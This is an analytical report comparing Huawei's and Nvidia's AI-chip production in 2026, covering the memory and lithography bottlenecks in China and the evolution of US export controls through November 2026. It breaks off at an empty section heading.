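By September 2026, Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 pods to over 370 customers, up from about 300 pods a year earlier. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that these pods use the older 910C chip. Even with the full 384 chips in each, 1,000 pods would contain only 384,000 chips.

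The larger pods each need many more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 full pods. Huawei says its technology can link a million processors, but a cluster of that size would use two-thirds of all the AI chips Huawei makes in a year.

This may be why Huawei's plans for the next pod look inconsistent. In its 2025 roadmap, Huawei promised 15,488 Ascend 960s in one system, but *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026) describes a pod of 4,096. Shilov still gives the larger number for a "cluster", so Huawei may now plan to reach it by joining several pods.

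### Total output

Nvidia's advantage over Huawei is larger in total computing power than per chip, because Nvidia also makes more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, nearly four times as many. The average Nvidia chip is also between six and seven times as powerful. Huawei's estimated output is therefore equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's total. At the end of Epoch AI's range most optimistic for Huawei, the figure is 6%.

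McGuire made similar projections a year earlier. The middle case used the higher public estimates of Huawei's production, and the high case doubled those estimates.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei's chips | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 2026 | 1 million | 6.75 million | About 2% |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
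| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Just under 4% |
| McGuire, middle case | 2027 | 2 million | 10.1 million | 1% |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

McGuire argues for strict export controls, but the high case made generous assumptions about Huawei, and Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is close to that case. The figures for 2027 now look somewhat pessimistic about Huawei, because they assume it will make only Ascend 950s that year. But even if all four million chips in the high case were 960s, which have twice the TPP, Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's output.

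Huawei's 2026 total also depends partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, close to this year's total, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. This probably underestimates Huawei's output, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which use simpler memory that Chinese firms can already make in quantity.

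Epoch AI also considers a very optimistic case, in which China expands its HBM production 18-fold by the end of 2030 and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia's 4.5 million chips in 2025 were equivalent to roughly 9 million H100s, and its 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million. Even in this case, Huawei would be four to five years behind in annual output, about the same as its lag in arithmetic per chip.

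### Other chipmakers and national totals

Counting companies other than Nvidia and Huawei widens the gap. McGuire estimates that Google's AI chips for 2025 had 34% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, which would add only about 12% to Huawei's 2025 total in the high case. These figures leave out Amazon in the United States and Alibaba, Baidu and Biren in China, which also add to their countries' totals.

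Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI chips, measured by computing power. This implies that China will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Google has kept pace with Nvidia since 2025, the two American companies together will produce about 31 million, 28 times as much as China.

The gap in installed compute (the chips each country has) is much smaller. Epoch AI puts the American share at 72% and the Chinese share at 10%, a ratio of only about seven to one. The gap is smaller because American companies sell many of their chips abroad, and China has bought a lot of them. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, while Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Most of the Nvidia chips were versions weakened to comply with the export rules.

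Chinese buyers may since have switched to domestic chips. In ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu says that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei admits that Nvidia's sales there are hard to count. Even if the claim is true, China may not have much more compute, because export controls have held back Nvidia's Chinese sales.

Current spending suggests how installed computing power will grow in each country. In late 2025, American cloud companies were investing about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. According to McGuire, Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027, assuming American controls on AI chips remained in place.

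## What holds back Chinese production of AI chips?

In 2026, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many of its best AI chips Huawei can make. SMIC can probably produce more processor dies than Huawei has HBM to equip. By 2028, Chinese HBM should be less scarce, and the weakness of the processors will account for more of the gap with the United States. The processors are weaker because SMIC has to make them with DUV lithography machines, while TSMC uses more advanced EUV machines.

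### Printing 7-nanometre circuits with DUV machines

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light, λ, and on its numerical aperture, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The closest possible spacing from one line to the next is:

spacing = λ / (2 × NA)

The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Their limit is therefore about 71 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a standard EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 has a limit of about 20 nanometres. The densest wiring in a 7-nanometre process repeats roughly every 40 nanometres, which is too fine for a single DUV exposure.

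SMIC can make finer patterns by splitting the work into several steps. In one common method, the factory prints coarse lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, so the pattern is twice as dense. Repeating the process makes it four times as dense, and further exposures cut the walls into separate wires. Doubling is enough for a spacing of 40 nanometres, but not for the roughly 30 nanometres that a 5-nanometre process needs.

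Each extra pass adds time and expense, and its pattern has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. If each pass ruined only 0.5% of the dies, 40 extra passes would ruin 18% of them. SMIC could push DUV further, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise its transistor density by about 20%, to 137 million per square millimetre. TSMC plans a 1.6-nanometre process by 2028 and a 1.4-nanometre one by 2029. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly half of TSMC's density over that period, because both companies are improving at about the same pace.

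### Could SMIC make up for this with volume?

In the 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, McGuire estimated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia's computing power. If 30% of the dies worked and 75% of those survived packaging, 22.5% would end up in finished chips, and Huawei would need 11 million wafers. If only 10% worked and 50% of those survived packaging, 5% would end up in finished chips, and Huawei would need 4.5 times as many wafers.

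SMIC's total capacity is about six million wafers of that size a year, mostly for older processes. But the yields are assumptions, and the figure of 200 million chips depends on Nvidia's chip being 26 times as fast as Huawei's. If the gap is ninefold, as Huawei's newer roadmap implies, the figure falls to about 67 million, which is still about 45 times as many chips as Huawei will make in 2026.

SMIC could do much more for Huawei without coming close to matching Nvidia. McGuire says that China makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year on its 7-nanometre lines. If those chips were all the size of the Huawei phone chip in Epoch AI's yield example, with the same defect density, they would use about four times as much silicon as all the Ascend 950s Huawei is expected to make in 2026. This is a rough estimate because outsiders don't know the real yields, but it suggests that Huawei could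 make more AI processors by making fewer phones, if it had enough memory for the processors.

SMIC has little spare capacity. It ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7% in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), while capacity grew by less than 2%. The brokerage analysts 付 and 王 (2026) report in *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* that SMIC's managers expect supply to stay tight in 2027. A Maybank analyst quoted by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* says that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

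These figures are weaker evidence of a shortage of AI processors than they look. The AI-related orders that SMIC singled out were for power-management chips, specialised memory and controllers, most of which use older processes. Customers may also be waiting for Ascend chips because Huawei lacks the memory for them, regardless of how busy SMIC is.

### Why HBM is the tighter limit

An HBM stack contains eight or more memory dies, and one bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), citing two unnamed people, puts CXMT's yield on HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, at 20–30%. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%.

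The difference per layer may be much smaller. If all the losses came from the layers of an eight-die stack, independently of one another, a 25% yield would mean that each layer succeeded 84% of the time, and a 70% yield would mean 96%. At those rates, a 12-die stack would yield about 13% and 59%, so CXMT's disadvantage would grow as stacks get taller.

In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and it will cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers have few other sources, and HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Reuters also reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50%, as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

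CXMT is good at making ordinary memory but is still learning to stack it. It had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest supplier.

Huawei relied largely on foreign memory in 2025. Chinese firms had bought about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, just before American controls on them took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of these, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, but if one package in five fails, Huawei uses ten for every chip it can sell. By the end of 2025 it had made about 610,000 910Cs, which took 6.1 million stacks, and 300,000 of the smaller 910B, which took 1.5 million. That left 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

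Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production that year divides up as follows:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Simpler memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

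The smuggling figures are very uncertain, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors. The third row is also open to doubt. Downing (2026) reported in late November 2026, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the source. Cutting open a few 950DTs from different months would help to show where their memory comes from. A teardown of the 910C found Samsung or SK Hynix memory.

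CXMT plans to expand fast. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the company was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expects 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so most of the 2026 expansion will affect chip production in 2027. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, which is consistent with either the early part of this expansion or a factory that fails to increase its output.

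### How much of the gap is memory?

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's advantage over Huawei into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. The calculation includes only Huawei chips that use Chinese-made HBM, and excludes stockpiled or smuggled HBM and the simpler memory in the 950PR.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
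| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. For 2026, about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, each worth roughly half an H100, come to 120,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 23 million is about 190 times as much. The overall gap between the two companies is smaller, since Huawei's full output, including its other chips, is one twenty-sixth of Nvidia's. The roughly 200-fold gap therefore shows how much Huawei still depends on other kinds of memory.

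High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for about 80% of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia in 2026 but only about half in 2028, measured on a logarithmic scale so that multiplied factors add. More HBM would still help Huawei in 2028, but each gigabyte would go into a much weaker chip than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provided that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

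The 2028 figure depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia's main chip that year, the Rubin Ultra, will have. Nvidia hasn't announced the amount. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, while early reports put it at a terabyte. With a terabyte in each chip, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many from the same memory supply, and the gap would fall from 100 towards 25. Epoch AI also treats SemiAnalysis's wafer figures as levels reached only at the end of each year, then adds the five-month delay. Together, these two timing assumptions cut its 2026 estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

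The gap is different again when measured in memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model is generating text. Nvidia ships about 70 times as much bandwidth as Huawei gets from Chinese HBM in 2026, and 32 times as much in 2028. So China's memory expansion should help it more in running models than in training them.

### Chinese machines for Chinese factories

SMIC and CXMT could expand more easily if China made its own tools. It is getting better at this, but very unevenly. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese firms supplied 35% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier and 10–15% before the controls. They supplied 40% of the equipment for etching and for depositing thin films, and multi-patterning relies heavily on both steps. Much of this equipment probably goes into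 older processes, though. The Chinese firm Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines.

China lags far behind in lithography. In July 2026 The Straits Times, citing a source, reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* that a group led by Shanghai Aishengna had begun producing immersion DUV machines, an advanced type that uses a film of water, and would deliver them to major chipmakers that year. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move towards limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the planned output at five machines a year, compared with about 130 from ASML. Chinese factories still buy from ASML, which made about 16% of its sales in China in the first half of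 2026.

A new lithography machine also needs a chipmaker willing to risk wafers on it. Few will volunteer while they can still buy from ASML, and the machine can't improve much until it is used. Huawei seems to be solving this problem by paying toolmakers and pressing chipmakers to try their products. Citing a Financial Times investigation, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that SMIC is testing a DUV machine co-developed by the Shanghai firm Yuliangsheng, and that Huawei is testing it on its own lines. The machine's projection lenses come from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If that supply ended, the machine would need Chinese lenses of similar quality. Repeat orders from SMIC for a machine with such lenses would be a sign of progress.

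**The EUV project** is at a much earlier stage. According to TechSpot, a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 that fills nearly a whole factory floor. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) adds that former ASML engineers built it under false names, with parts from older ASML machines. The prototype can produce EUV light, but in August 2026 it still hadn't made a chip. Huawei's Richard Yu has since confirmed that China is developing EUV, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

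In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, gives the source's power as 15 watts. ASML needed about 250 watts to print about 125 wafers an hour. If speed were proportional to power, a 15-watt source would allow seven or eight. An EUV machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer without blurring the image.

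Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also quotes Ahn as saying that a DUV machine China announced with great fanfare a few years ago has not, to Ahn's knowledge, gone into mass production. That is a fair reason to discount announcements, but less of a reason to discount the DUV machines now going to factories, because customers will soon know whether they work.

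### What the state pays for and demands

China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014, nearly three times the $52.7 billion that the American CHIPS Act authorised in 2022. It planned for Chinese firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. CSIS attributes part of the shortfall to customers, who kept choosing better foreign products when they could.

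The Chinese government has reportedly told companies to buy domestic chips and chipmaking tools even when foreign ones are better, and in 2024 it told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Provinces have also set goals. Zhejiang, for example, aims to design and make chips at 7 to 3 nanometres within five years.

Quotas for domestic equipment give Chinese toolmakers the production experience they need, but they hurt Chinese chipmakers. A worse etching machine lowers yields until its maker fixes the faults, and SMIC has hardly any idle capacity to make up for the lost output. A quota will raise the domestic share of equipment sales whether or not the tools are good. Yields on advanced processes would be better evidence of their quality, but SMIC doesn't publish them.

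### Ways round the bottleneck

Huawei's roadmap shows computing power per chip quadrupling from 2026 to 2028. SMIC's denser process provides only a factor of about 1.2, so Huawei has to achieve the remaining factor of 3.3 mostly by putting more silicon into each package.

**Larger packages** are a sensible choice for a country that is good at packaging, but they are risky because one bad joint can waste every expensive part inside. If each part had a 98% chance of being joined correctly, a package with six parts would succeed 89% of the time and one with 24 parts only 62%. Nvidia is also moving to larger packages, with better processors. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times that of the largest single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

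Bigger packages also don't increase the number of transistors SMIC gets out of a wafer. A chip with twice as much silicon does twice as much work, but SMIC can make only half as many of them. This doesn't matter while memory limits production and SMIC has dies to spare. Once processor wafers are the limit, Huawei can bring each chip's specifications much closer to Nvidia's while barely increasing the total computing power it produces.

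**Doing without HBM** has made the most difference so far, since half of Huawei's chips in 2026 are 950PRs, which don't use it. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but this slows it little when reading prompts. A model can process the words of a 1,000-word prompt together, so it uses each number it fetches from memory about 1,000 times. Writing the answer takes more bandwidth, because the model produces one word at a time and has to fetch the numbers again for each.

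Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has nearly the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR, so American companies can divide up the work in the same way. Epoch AI also saw no sign in Huawei's published memory plans that the company intended to rely more on this approach, though a shortage could change those plans. If customers who could have had chips with HBM placed large orders for 950PRs instead, that would show that the design is more than a stopgap.

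LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking processor circuits, is the longer-term bet. HBM manufacturers join memory layers with solder bumps, which are too large and too far apart to connect a processor split across two dies. Huawei instead joins copper pads directly, a technique called hybrid bonding. Signals can then travel a short distance between layers rather than a long one across the chip, which saves time and power.

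Stacking could also let a chip exchange more data with its memory. A chip exchanges this data through its edges, and doubling its length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the length of the edges. Memory bonded directly on top of the processor could exchange data through the whole surface.

Huawei's first folded phone chip, from 2026, shows a real gain. The company reports 41% less power and a 13% higher peak speed, but it measured them at different settings, so a user gets one or the other. It also folded only the most critical parts of the chip. Huawei plans to raise density from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. Two layers of its present process could reach only about 310 million, so the 2031 target requires a third layer, a denser process or both.

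China has some of what it needs to stack chip layers. The Chinese firm YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in storage chips, and most of the machines for joining two layers are not subject to export controls. Besi, the leading maker of one type, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The controlled tools matter more for raising yields and going beyond two layers. Heat is another obstacle, since an Ascend AI chip gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

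LogicFolding can make each chip faster and more efficient but, like larger packages, it doesn't increase the total supply of transistors. Although the 400 million transistors are stacked above one square millimetre of the package, SMIC still has to print every layer on a wafer. For AI, the test will be whether Huawei can supply large folded processors to ordinary customers in large numbers. It doesn't plan to offer one until the Ascend 990 in 2030.

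### When could the limits ease?

Most of the disagreement is about EUV.

| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the Shenzhen machine by 2028 |
| People close to that project | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Its light source on the market in three to five years |
| Epoch AI | No Chinese machines for advanced lithography until after 2030 |
| Experts interviewed by Jo | Probably no viable machine within ten years |

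The first two dates come from Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* and refer to working chips, which are still far from profitable production. ASML delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, and chips made with EUV went on sale 13 years later, in 2019. If a Chinese copy took 70% as long, the average that Mansfield and colleagues found for imitators, the Shenzhen prototype would lead to commercial chips in about 2034. This estimate is crude. The date could be later, because the firms in their data could buy the same equipment as the innovator, or earlier, because the Shenzhen team has former ASML engineers and ASML parts.

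Optimists usually look at the whole chip industry. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes industry observers who expect much bigger breakthroughs in the next three years, as Chinese firms in design, equipment, packaging and materials advance together. Ma writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but some Western analysts share part of this view. CSIS thinks any advantage the United States has gained from its controls may be short-lived, and cites a forecast that Chinese firms would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026.

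McGuire expects China's shortage to get worse in 2028 and 2029, because demand for computing power is growing faster than Chinese factories can increase production. Epoch AI thinks Huawei may catch up eventually, but probably not by 2030. It points out that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants by then, so CXMT also has to catch up with competitors that are still expanding.

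Both sides could be right, since Chinese firms can win most of their home market while that market stays short of chips. A rising domestic share is a poor guide to output if imports are falling. For AI hardware, the pessimists are using the better measure, and their case looks strong for the rest of the decade. It is weakest on memory, where China already has a large manufacturer and mainly needs better yields. If CXMT raised its HBM3E yield from 25% to 50% in 2027, it would double its output from the same number of wafers.

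## How have US export controls changed, and what are they for?

Between 2019 and 2026, the United States extended its export controls from a single Chinese company, Huawei, to fast AI chips, then to the memory inside them, and finally to foreign data centres that rent them out. It also loosened the controls twice, reopening sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 and of the much faster H200 in January 2026. These reversals reflect two strategies that are hard to combine. One is to deny China good chips, and the other is to sell it second-rate ones so that it has less reason to build its own.

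### From one company to a class of chips

The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei could still send its designs to TSMC in Taiwan. In 2020 the department closed this gap by extending its controls to foreign-made chips for Huawei produced with American tools or software, which every leading foundry uses. It added SMIC to the list that December.

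On 7 October 2022 the department began controlling chips by their performance, whoever the Chinese buyer was. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave mainly military reasons, such as China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. A chip needed a licence, which the US government would normally refuse, if it met both of these conditions:

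- a score of at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP
- a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second when exchanging data with other chips

The second condition was included because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links between the chips leave even fast ones waiting for data.

The same rule restricted the supply of American tools and expertise to Chinese factories that make processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or advanced memory. Washington no longer had a body like CoCom for coordinating with its allies, so it negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan separately. Both countries introduced controls on advanced chipmaking machines in 2023.

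### How Nvidia designed chips to fit under the limits

Nvidia's A100 was just over the limit, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was the same chip with its links slowed to 400. In 2023 it slowed the H100's links in the same way to make the H800. Both chips were as fast as the originals at arithmetic in the number formats that AI models use, and good programmers could partly work around the slower links.

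In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed condition, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough to put a chip under control. It also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / area of the processor dies in square millimetres

Without the performance density measure, a company could have sold small chips that each fell below the limit on total processing performance (TPP), and the customer could have connected several of them. A small chip with a modest TPP can still have a high density, so the new measure covers it. The strictest controls applied to a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

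A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. According to the National Law Review, the government had 25 days to decide whether a sale of these chips to China could go ahead without a licence.

Nvidia responded with the H20. These figures are based on the company's specifications.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
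|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

The H20's TPP was about 1% below the 2,400 limit and its density was below 3.2, so neither tier of the rule covered it. It could do 15% as much arithmetic as an H100. But the rule didn't limit link speed or memory bandwidth, so Nvidia restored full-speed links and added faster memory than the H100 had. As a result, the H20 was poor for training models but good for generating text, which depends mostly on memory.

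### Memory, and then the rest of the world

The October 2023 rule did little to stop Huawei from making its own chips with foreign memory. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They covered stacks with a bandwidth above two gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every HBM stack then in production. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. These aims went well beyond the concerns about weapons and surveillance cited in 2022.

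In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost nothing. Most other countries faced a cap of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Some buyers could get chips outside the cap, for example through a special authorisation for data-centre operators that accepted additional obligations, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also introduced the first controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for some of the most advanced closed models.

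The rule was meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries. But it also rationed chips to friendly countries, and both their governments and the chip industry objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it, and the replacement took 18 months.

### The reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and link speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Few sales followed, partly because Chinese officials discouraged firms from buying the chip and questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors", which the company denied.

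Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump offered China the H200, which does 6.7 times as much arithmetic as the H20. The new policy took effect on 15 January 2026. The Federal Register (2026) gives its limits as a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. For chips under both limits, officials would judge each application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of denial. An exporter has to show that:

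- sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them
- China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each batch
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely

The limits seem to have been drawn around existing products. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so it only just qualifies. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000 and exceeds both limits. The rule also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it was published, so Nvidia can't design another chip like the H20 to fit just under the limits.

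TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the policy applies only to exports from the United States. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they do. It probably taxes them as imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, then pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

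Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced it had stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

All these rules controlled where chips went, but a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau decided that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export. The bureau confirmed that position in 2014, long before anyone rented tens of thousands of chips to train a model.

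A new rule has narrowed this gap since 19 November 2026. It followed allegations that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, had passed Nvidia chips to China. The bureau issued the rule, but, unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

The rule doesn't declare renting to be an export. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. In H100s, the threshold is:

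12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 760 chips

The number is smaller for newer chips. About 222 B300s reach the threshold, so three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks (216 chips) would just fit under it. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the threshold.

The limit applies to each data centre rather than each customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites count together if they are networked to share work as a single unit. A Chinese company could therefore still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. The rule should restrict training more than everyday use, because training a large model requires the chips to exchange data constantly, while separate groups of chips can answer different users' questions.

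The rule also requires a licence when an operator starts with other customers and later gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP, even if the operator had nothing to do with the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable.

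Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted to China. American-headquartered companies are exempt if suppliers file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The remote-access rules exempt recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which could matter a lot to a company like ByteDance, whose main business depends on such systems.

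The new rule also makes it harder for foundries and packaging firms to treat a chip as unrestricted when its designer is in one of the countries that now face licensing. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule as well, keeping one of its aims, controlling chips in third countries, but dropping the caps on most of the world.

### What Congress may add

On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. It includes versions of three chip bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

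- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict more sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar controls.

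The text would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access, according to McGuire, who is quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Only Congress can repeal a law, whereas an administration can reverse its own rule, as happened with the H20. McGuire adds that negotiators softened the MATCH Act, though it would still stop the use of American technology in several important tools that China can now buy. Under the compromise, ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

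The bill's chances improved on 3 December, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to keep a similar proposal out of the defence bill. Beijing objects to the new measures, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its complaints as early as July.

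### Denial: keep the lead as large as possible

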